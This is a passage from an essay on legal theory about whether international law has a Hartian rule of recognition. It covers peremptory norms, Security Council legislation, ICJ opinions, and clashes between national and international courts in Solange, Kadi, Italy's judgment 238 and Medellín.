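Hart then criticised writers who exaggerated the likeness between international and national law. He thought the two were alike in function and content, but that in form international law was closer to the law of a simple society that has only primary rules. He rejected two candidates for international law's rule of recognition. The first was *pacta sunt servanda*, which he rejected because not all obligations come from treaties. The second was Kelsen's basic norm, that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. Hart called this a "useless reduplication" of the fact that states accept certain rules as binding.

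The charge is clearer if we compare Kelsen's norm with the English rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Someone who knows the English rule can tell that a statute passed yesterday is law, even though nobody has yet obeyed or broken it. Kelsen's norm cannot be used like this. To find out whether states ought to give diplomats immunity, we first have to find out whether they generally do so and regard it as required. Once we know that, we already know that they have the rule, and we learn nothing more by adding that states ought to follow their customary rules.

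In *International Law: System or Set?*, the legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque objects that Hart misunderstood Kelsen. Kelsen's norm concerns what states ought to do, so it does not simply repeat the fact of what they do. This is a good defence of Kelsen, who wanted to explain how the conduct of states could make anything binding, but it doesn't help a lawyer who needs a test for what counts as law.

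Hart thought international law could be law without a rule of recognition, the test for whether other rules are valid. He regarded such a rule as a luxury of advanced societies. His example of a rule that doesn't need one was the English custom of baring the head in church. Once we know that people accept the custom as a standard, there is no further question of whether it is valid. Hart thought the same was true of the rules between states.

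Payandeh finds this inconsistent, because Hart called the simple society "pre-legal" but said that international law, which is like it, is law. Hart's warning that the word "law" covers more than the central case is a fair answer. Payandeh's objection about unused rules is harder to answer. If rules of international law exist only because states accept and practise them, then rules that states don't use should not count. Yet lawyers don't doubt that Article 94 of the United Nations Charter is law, although the Security Council has hardly ever used the power it grants to enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice.

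Hart could reply that states accept a rule that treaties bind their parties, and that this rule covers every article of a treaty, whether or not it has been used. But like the English rule, this one lets a lawyer identify an obligation before anyone has acted on it. Although it applies only to treaties and the states that join them, within those limits it is hard to distinguish from a rule of recognition.

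One of these limits would disappear if states generally recognised that treaties among many states could bind states that had not joined, as some writers argued. Hart wrote that such treaties would then in effect be legislation, and international law would have "distinct criteria of validity". Suppose states accepted a rule that a treaty binds every state once two-thirds have ratified it. Iran and Kazakhstan, which have stayed out of the 2016 amendment on HFCs, would then have a duty to cut these chemicals, and a lawyer could establish this by counting ratifications.

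### Lefkowitz on officials and subjects

Payandeh mainly objects that Hart judged international law by its resemblance to the law of a state. If secondary rules matter because they cure certain defects, then any arrangement that cures those defects should suffice, whatever its form. He adds that states often lack a judge for their own constitutional disputes. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the United States Supreme Court declined to decide a dispute between senators and President Carter over ending a treaty because it was a political question. Jeremy Waldron, in *International Law: 'A Relatively Small and Unimportant' Part of Jurisprudence?*, admires what Hart wrote about sovereignty and sanctions but finds his use of secondary rules obtuse. States make treaties, so they must have at least some rules of change.

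In *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, Lefkowitz (2017) argues that these critics have missed Hart's point. A society may be simple because it has no secondary rules, or because it has no division of labour and everybody makes, applies and enforces the rules together. Lefkowitz thinks Hart mainly meant the lack of a division of labour when he wrote about international law. In Chapter X, Hart denies that states have rules of change and adjudication "which provide for legislature and courts", which is a narrower claim than that they have no rules of change or adjudication at all.

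On this reading, a treaty is like a contract because it changes the obligations of those who make it. Hart mentioned the absence of such powers only as an extreme case, so he did not suppose that ordinary simple societies lacked them. States lack a body that can change the general rules for everyone. They have courts only for states that agree to appear, and although rules limit reprisals, the injured state still carries them out. This reading also explains how Hart could say that states change their law deliberately and yet lack the rules of change of a legal system.

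Lefkowitz thinks Hart used "rule of recognition" for two things: a guide that people use to find out what the law is, and the practice by which officials hold one another to certain standards and so make those standards law. In the slides for a talk, also called *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, he concedes that it would be "clearly false" to deny that international law has general criteria of the sort a guide provides. But he thinks Hart was talking about the practice of officials. In Britain, most citizens take no part in this practice, so they learn something when they are told that a rule is valid because Parliament enacted it. Among states, the governments that have to follow the rules are also the ones whose practice makes those rules law, so calling a rule valid adds little to saying that governments treat it as law.

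International law would therefore need something like a class of officials, with authority over the states subject to it, before it became a legal system. In a later book chapter, *H.L.A. Hart*, Lefkowitz (2020) again argues that Hart was not the sceptic about international law that many believe he was. Lefkowitz does not think the lack of officials is a reason to deny that international law is law, but he thinks it makes that law worse at producing order, and that reformers should remember how weak a tool it can be. He finds Payandeh's comparison with constitutional disputes unconvincing, because those disputes leave most of the law settled in a well-run state, while similar doubts between states affect many more of the rules.

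### Haque on the missing criterion

Haque objects that Lefkowitz leaves out Kelsen, whom Hart was arguing against. Hart's book mentions Kelsen more often than anyone except Austin. In the last section of Chapter X, Hart gives three paragraphs to the missing institutions and four pages to the claim that international law has a basic norm. He and Kelsen agreed that states had no central bodies to make and apply general law, but Kelsen still thought that international law was a single legal order. They had the same dispute about national law, where such institutions do exist, so the dispute can hardly have been about institutions. There too, Hart saw no need for a further norm requiring people to obey a constitution that the courts already accepted. Haque concludes that Hart thought states lacked a shared social rule for identifying their law.

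Hart's remark about treaties that bind outsiders fits this reading well. Lefkowitz thinks such treaties would divide the world into rulers and ruled. But as Haque points out, if two-thirds of states could legislate for all, there would still be no standing legislature and no separate class of rulers. A government in the majority on HFCs might be in the minority on fishing the next year. The only change would be a new general test for what counts as law, which Hart said would be enough to give international law its own criteria of validity.

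Haque also cites Hart's 1968 essay "Kelsen's Doctrine of the Unity of Law", which argues that a rule belongs to a country's legal system if the country's courts recognise it as part of that system. Hart then considered communities that have no courts and leave punishment to the injured party, and noted that international law was like this "at least according to Kelsen". He thought the test for such communities would presumably have to be "recognition by the society or the community", and that one would have to work out how much recognition was enough. So Hart could at least imagine a community of states determining which rules belong to its law, as courts do within a country.

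Neither reading fits everything that Hart wrote. The 1968 passage is brief and tentative, and it came seven years after the book. In the book, Hart made acceptance by officials a condition of any legal system, which favours Lefkowitz. Haque's best answer is that governments are both the officials and the subjects of international law. Lefkowitz does not rule this out entirely, since he treats a complete overlap between officials and subjects as a limiting case, the germ of a legal system. Hart also thought that a list on a monument could begin to unify a society's rules, which does not obviously require officials. He probably never carefully separated having unified rules from having officials, because a modern state has both. Haque seems to better explain why Hart refused to call international law a system, while Lefkowitz better explains why Hart kept comparing it with a society that has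 no officials.

If Lefkowitz is right, states would need bodies with real authority over them for international law to become a full legal system. He allows that the growth of international tribunals and rule-making agencies might be a start, if their decisions help to make the law and are not just expert opinions about what states already accept. If Haque is right, a decentralised order could become a full legal system without any new body. Governments would have to share a test for what counts as law and hold one another to it. Whether they do is a question of fact, so the answer could have changed since 1961, and Haque, among others, thinks it has.

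However, a shared test would not cure all the defects Hart described. It would reduce doubt about which rules are law, and if it included treaties that bind outsiders, states could also change the general rules on purpose. But it would not give anyone the authority to decide who had broken the rules. The two governments that seized each other's trawlers could agree on what their fishing treaty means and still disagree about where the boats had been.

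## The search for an international rule of recognition since 1969

Hart published *The Concept of Law* eight years before states adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. States have since ranked some of their law above the rest, and most international lawyers now think that states share a test for what counts as law. Nobody has enacted that test, so anyone who wants to write it down has to build it from a few treaty articles, some Security Council resolutions, court opinions and expert reports.

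### Peremptory norms

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Under Article 64, a peremptory norm that emerges later ends any existing treaty that conflicts with it. In 1713, for example, Spain granted Britain a thirty-year right to supply enslaved Africans to Spain's American colonies. If that agreement had had no time limit, the rule in Article 64 would have made it void once the ban on slavery became peremptory.

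Payandeh explains that a norm gets this status in two steps. It must first become part of general international law in one of the ordinary ways, usually as custom. States as a whole must then accept that it allows no exceptions, and one government's dissent does not prevent this.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) fill in much of what the convention left open. (The Commission is a group of 34 lawyers whom the General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law.) The conclusions interpret "as a whole" to mean a very large and representative majority of states. They also extend the ranking beyond treaties. A customary rule never comes into existence if it would conflict with a peremptory norm, and an existing one ceases to exist if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm. A decision of an international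 organisation creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with such a norm. An annex gives eight examples: the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, apartheid and racial discrimination, slavery, and torture, plus the basic rules of the law of war and the right of peoples to self-determination.

Orakhelashvili, in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, considers most of the conclusions obvious restatements of the International Law Commission's earlier work. Governments were more cautious. The Commission asked the General Assembly to take note of the conclusions, one of the mildest responses available to it, but the Assembly's members could not agree that autumn and postponed the subject to the next session.

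Nobody has a general power to decide which norms are peremptory or which treaties they make void. Article 66 of the Vienna Convention lets a state take a dispute about Articles 53 and 64 to the International Court of Justice, but only if both sides have joined the convention and neither has opted out of that clause. A peremptory norm does not by itself give the court jurisdiction. In 2006, the court accepted that the ban on genocide was peremptory but declined to hear the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claim against Rwanda, because Rwanda had not consented to its jurisdiction.

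### The Charter and the Security Council

Article 103 of the United Nations Charter creates another ranking. If a member's obligations under the Charter conflict with those under "any other international agreement", the Charter obligations prevail. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so that duty also takes priority over other agreements.

In 1992 the UN Security Council required Libya to surrender two men accused of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to try them itself, and asked the International Court of Justice for interim protection. The court refused, holding that the Council's decision appeared to prevail over the treaty.

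Koskenniemi (2006) compiled the report of a Commission study group that he chaired. The group discussed both Article 103 and peremptory norms as rules for resolving conflicts, but gave them different effects. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, while a treaty that conflicts with the Charter gives way only to the extent of the conflict. Libya's treaty therefore stayed in force, and Libya could have relied on it on any matter the Council had not touched. The group also thought Charter obligations should prevail over custom, although Article 103 mentions only agreements.

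Until 2001 the Security Council had mostly used its powers to address particular crises. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The resolution had no time limit and named no country. Much of its text came from a 1999 treaty that only a handful of states had then ratified. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to prevent non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

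Payandeh regards these resolutions as legislation in Hart's sense. When the Council imposed the contents of a treaty on governments that had not joined it, it came close to the case Hart had imagined, in which treaties bind outsiders. But those governments had joined the Charter, which gave the Council its power, so Resolution 1373 is more like a regulation that a minister issues under a statute than like a statute. The Council can act in this way only where it finds a threat to peace, although it decides for itself what counts as one, with nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. Some courts have refused to apply its sanctions without reviewing them, but no court has a general power to annul a resolution.

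### Two advisory opinions

In its 2006 conclusions, the study group said that international law is a legal system and "not a random collection" of norms. The full report named Hart in a footnote as holding the opposite view. The group found no ranking among treaties, custom and general principles as such. It recommended reading rules as compatible where possible, and turning to a ranking where that was not possible.

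The International Court of Justice worked in much this way in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, its advisory opinion of July 2025. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a United Nations body and does not bind states. The General Assembly had asked what states must do to protect the climate, and the court based its answer on the climate treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law, the ozone agreements (including the amendment on HFCs), and the customary duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate.

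The court rejected several governments' argument that the climate treaties, as the more specific law, displaced the general rules. It thought the treaties helped to show what the customary duties required, and that custom helped to interpret the treaties. A state outside the treaties still has the customary duties. If it cooperates as a party would, this may show that it is meeting them, and if it doesn't, it has to show by other means that its policies are adequate.

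The opinion is good evidence that the world's main court treats treaty and custom as parts of one body of law. It also shows that a court may need little ranking, since the judges concluded that the supposed conflict did not exist.

A year earlier, in its July 2024 opinion on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, the same court did name a higher norm. It held that the right to self-determination is peremptory "in cases of foreign occupation". In its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands, it had avoided that word and said only that states owe it to all other states to respect self-determination. Article 53 requires that states as a whole accept a peremptory norm as allowing no exceptions, but the 2024 opinion stated its conclusion in one sentence and did not examine whether they do.

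The court then made little use of the ranking. It rejected an argument that the Oslo Accords, 1990s agreements between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, had reduced Israel's duties as an occupier, but it did so without declaring anything void. It interpreted the accords in light of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which no such agreement can deprive people under occupation of the convention's protection.

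### Writing the rule down

A lawyer who wanted to state the shared test might put it like this:

> A rule belongs to international law if it comes from a treaty in force, a general practice that states accept as law, or a general principle of law that they recognise, or if one of these sources authorised somebody to make it. It does not belong if it conflicts with a rule of general international law that states as a whole accept as allowing no exceptions. If a United Nations member's obligations under the Charter conflict with its obligations under another treaty, the Charter obligations prevail.

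For treaties and decisions, the first sentence does what Hart wanted from a rule of recognition. A lawyer can use it to establish that Iran must freeze terrorists' assets under Resolution 1373, whether or not Iran has ever frozen any. It is less helpful for custom, because the lawyer still has to find out what states do and what they accept as law. Hart made the same complaint about Kelsen's basic norm.

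Haque thinks that peremptory norms change this. In *International Law: System or Set?* he points out that, if the Commission is right, state practice and acceptance are no longer enough to make a customary rule. The rule must also be compatible with peremptory norms. This is convincing for regional customs. If a dozen neighbouring states regularly returned escaped slaves to their owners and believed that the law required it, their custom would exist in fact but would not be law.

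It is harder to think of a worldwide custom that would fail the improved test. Suppose nearly every state began torturing terrorism suspects and considered itself entitled to do so. The ban on torture is peremptory because states as a whole accept that it allows no exceptions, and they would no longer accept this. It would then be odd to call the ban peremptory, though one could insist that it survives until a new peremptory norm replaces it. For custom that binds everyone, the improved test still depends largely on what states accept.

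### Who thinks the rule exists

Payandeh thinks international law has a rule of recognition much like this one, with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice as a summary of its sources. Hart took it as a bad sign that international lawyers found the rule so hard to formulate. Payandeh answers that Hart never fully formulated one for any country either, and that American scholars still argue about their country's rule. Payandeh doesn't think new forms of law-making are a problem for the rule, because decisions of international organisations get their validity from the treaties that set them up. Where rules conflict, lawyers can prefer the later to the earlier and the specific to the general, as they do in domestic law.

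Jean d'Aspremont, a legal theorist who has adapted Hart's theory to international law, also holds that such a rule exists, and he emphasizes the role of the people who apply it. According to Hernandez (2015) in *The Determinability of Law*, d'Aspremont's view is that courts and other bodies read one another's decisions, notice that they are using the same tests, and so confirm those tests to one another. This doesn't require a supreme court, but judges and governments must mean roughly the same thing by terms such as "custom".

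Besson agrees that there is a single rule of recognition. The candidate rule fits her finding that the sources have no general ranking, because its first sentence lists them side by side. She regards the Charter's priority, stated in the rule's third sentence, as a special rule of conflict for members of one organisation. Hart called a rule of recognition a luxury, but Besson considers it a requirement, because states ought to be able to settle in advance how they will bind themselves. She also thinks the list of sources is partly protected from ordinary change, since states could not realistically discard Article 38 without almost universal agreement.

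Besson says that her theory sets standards for international law as well as describing it, so her argument that states need a rule of recognition is not evidence that they have one. Her better evidence is that states keep writing similar lists of sources into their arbitration agreements.

Even with a rule of recognition, international law might not be a legal system. Pavel (2018), in *Is International Law a Hartian Legal System?*, suggests that such a rule may already have been operating when Hart denied it, but concludes that international law still fails his test, for reasons other than his. In her view, Hart made the conditions for a legal system look simpler than they are, and a proper reading of him gives a richer account of law but a less precise test. If she is right, showing that states have a rule of recognition refutes Hart's argument but not his conclusion.

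Lefkowitz, in *Systematicity, normativity, and The Nature of International Law*, reaches a similar result from his view that Hart was mainly concerned with the division of labour. The candidate rule might order states' rules into a "system of laws". But Article 38, however well drafted, could not give states a "legal system", because governments would still do most of the legal work themselves. This distinction narrows the dispute, since Payandeh and Lefkowitz could accept the same three sentences and disagree only about whether to call the result a legal system.

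### Green's objections

Green (2022), in *The Precarious Rationality of International Law*, argues that lawyers should stop relying on an international rule of recognition. He starts with a case in which Italian courts had let people sue Germany over crimes that German forces committed in Italy during the Second World War. In 2012 the International Court of Justice studied state practice and held that allowing these suits violated Germany's immunity under customary law.

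Green then imagines that the court ruled for Italy on the ground that custom now depended on a coin toss, which Italy had won. Germany would protest that states had always determined custom by practice and belief. The court could answer that they had done so until shortly before the dispute, when the method changed. The answer is absurd, but it doesn't contradict any fact about what states did before. Green concludes that something other than past practice must explain why the ruling is wrong. A rule of recognition can't explain it, because the rule consists of what officials do and think, which is just more practice.

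Green would look instead to facts about what values such as peace and order require. In his view, treaties count as law because they help states coordinate peacefully, which a court that decided cases by tossing coins would not do. He finds this idea in the work of Lassa Oppenheim, who held in 1908 that lawyers should identify rules only by what states have accepted, and that the reason to do so was to serve peace and justice.

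This objection starts, like Kelsen's theory, from the view that no fact can by itself make anything binding. Hart could accept that and reply that he was describing how officials identify law, not trying to prove that they ought to identify it that way. Green accepts Hart's theory as sociology, but he objects when lawyers offer a convergence of official practice as the final reason why a treaty binds. That criticism has merit, but his own foundation looks no firmer in practice, because governments agree much more about Article 38 than about what justice requires, and he admits that somebody still has to work out the moral theory.

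His other objection is more damaging. If a rule of recognition is a shared practice, officials have to agree about it, and Green asks how much. For example, when the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of customary rules of war in 2005, the United States complained that it gave too much weight to written material, such as military manuals and General Assembly resolutions, and too little to the practice of the states most affected. Green notes that this was a disagreement about how to identify custom, not about whether the Red Cross had its facts right. If a rule of recognition requires extensive agreement on such matters, states don't have one.

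They do agree on more abstract statements, such as that custom is a source of law. But Green compares this to a professor telling a class only that states are bound by relevant and valid treaties, which teaches the students almost nothing they can use. D'Aspremont suggests that officials need only share a feeling that they are applying the same criteria. Green replies that they could all have this feeling and be mistaken.

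Payandeh answers objections of this kind by pointing to national law. Americans disagree about how to interpret their constitution, who has final authority over its meaning, and even whether it can be amended outside its own procedure, yet nobody infers that the United States lacks a rule of recognition. Green thinks this comparison only extends the difficulty to national law, and that assuming every legal system must have such a rule begs the question.

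Both treat agreement on the sources as uniform, but it varies greatly from source to source. Agreement on treaties is strong. Even the United States, which is not a party to the Vienna Convention, regards the convention's rules on making treaties as stating rules that apply to everyone. Few if any governments would deny being bound by a treaty they have ratified and that is in force. There is some agreement on custom, but it is weak, and it weakens further as the questions become more specific. The candidate rule is therefore a working test for treaties and for decisions under them, but for custom it does little more than name the source. This is awkward because the duty to keep treaties itself rests on custom, although nobody seriously disputes that particular custom.

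### Officials and the law that makes them officials

Hernandez identifies a circle in Hart's theory. A rule of recognition exists because officials follow it, so a legal system needs officials before it can exist. But people usually become officials under that system's rules.

British judges treat Acts of Parliament as law, and Acts of Parliament provide for the appointment of judges. This circularity causes more trouble among states, because governments are the main officials and international law helps decide who is a government. From 1949 to 1971, one government ruled mainland China from Beijing while another, in Taipei, held China's seat at the United Nations. If custom depends on state practice, a lawyer needs to know which government's acts counted as China's, and the rules that decide this are largely customary too.

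The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha proposes that officials are whoever the members of a group treat as officials. D'Aspremont adopts this definition for international law, where it can cover arbitrators, regulators and perhaps the Red Cross as well as judges and governments. Hernandez thinks it includes more people but leaves the reasoning circular. If other officials have to recognise an official, we must ask who recognised those other officials. Almost anyone could also claim authority by finding an audience.

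Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law who developed Hart's ideas, would look at how an institution works. A court can make decisions that bind the parties even when it gets the law wrong, and we can observe this without first finding a statute that calls it a court. This test works well for identifying the International Court of Justice, but it doesn't pick out governments, since a foreign ministry's opinion about a treaty binds nobody else.

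Hernandez answers that authority also depends on skill in a shared style of argument. International lawyers accept certain sources and methods of interpretation, and expect anyone who departs from the general rules to explain why. The profession accepts a new tribunal that argues in this style, and in turn limits what the tribunal can say. This plausibly explains how tribunals win respect. But Koskenniemi argued in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989) that lawyers can defend any course of action in the accepted style. If so, using that style well doesn't settle what the law is, though it does show who belongs to the profession.

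Tamanaha's answer is probably better than Hernandez allows. Many social roles depend on mutual recognition without difficulty. A banknote, for example, is money because people accept it, and each person accepts it because others will. The circle would be vicious only if we could not identify any officials before the legal rules were in place, but we can identify many governments without them. In 1960 most governments plainly controlled a territory and dealt with one another as governments. People could tell that France had a government without relying on a rule of custom. These undisputed governments could then decide the disputed case, as they did in 1971 when the General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing.

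Lefkowitz's *Solving the Chronological Paradox in Customary International Law* gives a similar answer to the puzzle of how new customs begin. States first come to share a standard of conduct, and it becomes law because officials follow a rule of recognition that treats custom as a source of law. In both cases, people first do something that doesn't depend on legal rules, and the legal status comes afterwards. This still leaves borderline cases, such as how much weight to give a United Nations committee's opinion on a human rights treaty, but a country's courts face them too.

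### Peremptory norms as a limit

Peremptory norms are the part of the candidate rule that looks most like the top of a hierarchy, and Haque writes that their significance "cannot be overrated". But unlike Kelsen's highest norm, they do not give other rules their validity, and they depend on the ordinary sources for their own existence. Besson adds that states revise them by the same procedure as other rules from the same source, except that the replacement must also be peremptory.

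Peremptory norms also override less than their name suggests. In the case between Germany and Italy, Italy argued that Germany should lose its immunity because its forces had broken peremptory norms. The International Court of Justice found no conflict and upheld Germany's immunity, although nobody denied the crimes. It reasoned that immunity rules determine which courts may hear a claim, while the peremptory norms governed the soldiers' conduct.

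Haque (2022) argues that the moral function of peremptory norms best explains both their content and their effects. He rejects the view, which he thinks the Commission's commentaries favour, that their defining feature is that states may not make exceptions to them. If he is right, moral principles that states have recognised but did not create may stand above treaties and custom. The 2024 opinion on the Palestinian territory fits this view rather well, because the court named a peremptory norm without counting how many states accepted it. Article 53 fits less well, because it makes acceptance by states part of the definition.

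On either view, peremptory norms limit what states can make into law, much as Germany's constitutional clause on human dignity, which parliament cannot abolish, limits what parliament can enact. Even if states no longer regarded any norm as peremptory, the Montreal Protocol would still bind its parties.

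## Courts that each claim the last word

Judges can agree on where international law comes from and still disagree about who decides when it conflicts with other law. A constitutional court gets its powers from a national constitution, and an international court from a treaty. If they give opposite answers, there is usually no court above them both. Judges and governments have faced this problem several times since the 1970s.

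### The Solange decisions

In the late 1960s, a German company obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of corn semolina from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Community required a deposit, which exporters lost if they did not use their licence in full. The company exported only part of the amount and lost DM 17,026.47. A Frankfurt court thought the deposit rules violated Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, and asked the European Court of Justice whether they were valid. In 1970 the European court upheld the rules and said that national law could not override Community law. The Frankfurt judges still disagreed, so they took the question to Germany's highest court.

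Article 24 of the Basic Law lets Germany transfer powers to international organisations. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* held that Article 24 does not allow such an organisation to change the constitution's basic structure, which includes fundamental rights. The Community had no directly elected parliament with legislative powers and no written list of rights. "As long as" (in German, *solange*) it had no such list, German courts could ask the Constitutional Court to test Community rules against the Basic Law, provided they had first asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling.

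The European court treated the Community's treaty as the highest rule, while the German court gave that place to the Basic Law. But the German judges said that they could never declare a Community rule invalid, only stop German officials from applying it. They also said that both courts had a duty to keep Community and German law in harmony. They then found that the deposit violated no fundamental right, so the company lost its money.

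Twelve years later, a firm that wanted to import preserved mushrooms from Taiwan brought a similar complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court reversed the condition in its *Solange II-decision* (1986). It would no longer test Community rules against the Basic Law as long as the European court generally protected rights to a standard substantially similar to Germany's. The judges noted that the European court had at first refused to consider national constitutional rights, but now treated the members' shared constitutional traditions as a source of rights that it must protect.

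The dates only partly support the view that Luxembourg gave in to a German threat. The European court took what the German judges called the "essential step" in its *Nold* judgment, issued two weeks before the first Solange decision. Lang, in *Solange I in the Mirror of Time and the Divergent Paths*, asks whether the German court was "driver or driven". The German court also relaxed its demands. In 1974 it asked for a list of rights adopted by a parliament, but in 1986 it accepted case law and some declarations by the Community's institutions.

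The German court had suspended its review without giving it up. In 2020 it used a related power and held that a European judgment approving the European Central Bank's bond purchases had no force in Germany. But it gave the bank three months to justify the purchases properly. The German parliament accepted the bank's explanation, and the purchases continued.

### Kadi

In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it suspected of supporting al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Kadi had no hearing and could not sue the United Nations, so he sued in the European Union's courts.

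In 2005 a lower EU court held that it could review the sanctions only against peremptory norms, because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. The European Court of Justice reversed this in September 2008. According to the Constitutional Court of Italy's *Judgment No. 238 Year 2014*, the European court held that it must review every EU measure, including those that carry out Security Council resolutions, and that no international agreement could set aside fundamental rights. It annulled the regulation as applied to Kadi because he had no effective judicial protection and the United Nations offered no adequate substitute.

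So the European court treated the Security Council much as the German court had treated the European one. It took the Union's founding treaties as its highest law and ruled only on the Union's regulation, not on the resolution behind it. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the Union could correct its procedure. Within that time, the European Commission, the Union's executive, sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again.

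Kadi sued again. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and its committee removed Kadi in October 2012. In July 2013 the European Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the second freeze. It did not consider the ombudsperson a substitute for a court, so, unlike the German judges in 1986, it did not relax its review. The ruling made little practical difference because Kadi was already off the list. He won both cases, but the Union kept his assets frozen until the United Nations removed him.

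Kirchmair thinks the European court should have found either that the Security Council had exceeded its powers or that its resolution violated the United Nations' own human rights standards. Those grounds would at least come from law that both sides share. But a regional court would then have had to judge the conduct of the Security Council, which had never agreed to the court's jurisdiction. Because the judges ruled only on the regulation, the Council could improve its procedure without admitting that it had broken any law.

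### Italy's judgment 238

After the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in 2012, Italy's parliament passed a statute in January 2013 to comply with the ruling. It required Italian courts to refuse cases covered by that immunity and allowed final judgments against Germany to be reopened. A court in Florence was hearing claims from three Italians whom German forces had captured in Italy and deported for forced labour. It asked the Constitutional Court whether the statute was constitutional.

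The Constitutional Court of Italy accepted that customary law gave Germany immunity, and said that no Italian court could review the international court's finding on this. But customary law takes effect in Italy through Article 10 of the constitution, and the judges held that Article 10 does not admit rules that conflict with the constitution's supreme principles. One of these is the right to go to court to defend one's rights. Immunity would have denied the victims this right completely, because they had no other court to go to. The judges therefore struck down the 2013 provision. They also struck down Italy's statute on the UN Charter, but only so far as it required Italian courts to comply with this judgment of the international court.

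The judges called the immunity rule "external to the Italian legal order", a phrase the dualist Triepel could have written. Anne Peters's *Let Not Triepel Triumph* (2014) makes the connection in its title. The reasoning is consistent, but it put the Italian government in an impossible position, because the judges said that Italy's commitment to comply with the international court "remains unchanged" after forbidding Italian courts to do what that commitment required.

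They also hoped to change international law. Immunity once covered everything a foreign state did, until Italian and Belgian courts helped limit it to acts of government, excluding commercial dealings. Custom depends on what states do, so judges who break a rule may also help replace it. In 2021 a court in Seoul refused Japan immunity for forcing women into sexual slavery during the Second World War, and Brazil's highest court refused Germany immunity over a fishing boat that a German submarine had sunk. But a few such rulings fall far short of the general practice of states needed to change custom.

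Italian courts applied the judgment, and *On human dignity and State sovereignty* recounts that in 2015 some of them ordered Germany to pay damages to former prisoners. Other claimants later tried to seize German state property in Rome. In April 2022 Germany went back to the International Court of Justice. The next day the Italian government issued a decree that stopped enforcement against Germany and set up an Italian state fund to pay the victims, and Germany dropped its request for urgent measures. The two courts still disagreed, but Italy's decision to pay the victims had removed most of the reason for the dispute.

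### Avena and Medellín

José Medellín, a Mexican who had lived in the United States since early childhood, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police read him his rights under American law but did not tell him, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires, that he could ask them to notify the Mexican consulate. A Texas court sentenced him to death. He first complained about this omission after his trial and direct appeal, which was too late under Texas law.

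Mexico sued the United States on behalf of its nationals on death row. In the *Avena* judgment of 2004, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín. Under the judgment, American courts had to review their convictions and sentences, whether or not the men had missed a deadline. The United States could choose how to carry out the reviews.

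President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with the judgment. A week later, his government gave notice that it was leaving the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue, although this did not cancel the judgment. The Texas courts refused to reopen Medellín's case, and he appealed to the Supreme Court.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Medellin by six votes to three in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The majority did not dispute that *Avena* bound the United States under international law. But their highest rule was the American constitution, under which a treaty that is not meant to take effect by itself becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute. The majority read the UN Charter's statement that each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's judgments as a promise of future action by governments and legislatures. The president alone could not turn that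 promise into domestic law. The majority also noted that nobody in the case had identified a country whose courts treated such judgments as automatically binding.

This left Congress free to act, much as the first Solange decision had left the Community free to improve its protection of rights, but Congress passed no law on the matter. Mexico went back to the International Court of Justice, which in July 2008 ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while the court considered Mexico's further request. Texas executed him on 5 August. In January 2009, the international court held that the United States had breached that order.

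Medellín was entitled to a review and never got one, even though a lawyer could describe the two legal orders as coexisting, since the Supreme Court never denied the international obligation and each court stayed within its own law. No later change in the law could help him, whereas delay and conditional acceptance had worked for the European courts partly because a government can repay a deposit or unfreeze a bank account. The American constitution did not require this result but left the choice to American officials. In 2004 the governor of Oklahoma had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, and cited *Avena* as a reason.

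### Why courts seldom fight to the end

No judge in these cases gave up their own highest rule. A constitutional court could hardly do so, because all its powers come from its constitution. If the German judges had held that the European Court of Justice could set aside the Basic Law at will, they would have denied the source of their own authority to decide the case.

The courts could still limit the damage, usually by separating a rule's validity from its application. The German judges left Community regulations valid in France, and the Italian judges left the immunity rule valid everywhere outside Italy. A court that rules only on what its own officials may do contradicts the other court without claiming to overrule it. It can also make its resistance depend on something the other side can change, such as the lack of a hearing. Both sides have reason to accept this because governments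 want the rest of the treaty to keep working and judges want other courts to respect their rulings.

However, political bodies rather than courts made some of these accommodations. The Security Council created the ombudsperson, the German parliament accepted the central bank's explanation, and the Italian government paid for the fund. A court can invite a compromise, but a body with a budget or a vote usually has to provide it. In *Medellín*, Congress was the only such body that could have bound Texas. These famous cases may also give too favourable an impression, because governments can quietly ignore an international ruling without any national court giving reasons, and such cases are much less likely to end up in textbooks.

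### Poland since 2021

A dispute in Poland does not fit the pattern well. In July 2021 the country's Constitutional Tribunal refused to accept the European Court of Justice's interim orders about Polish courts. In October it held that parts of the EU treaties, as the European court interpreted them, violated the Polish constitution. Both rulings concerned the European court's attempts to protect the independence of Polish judges.

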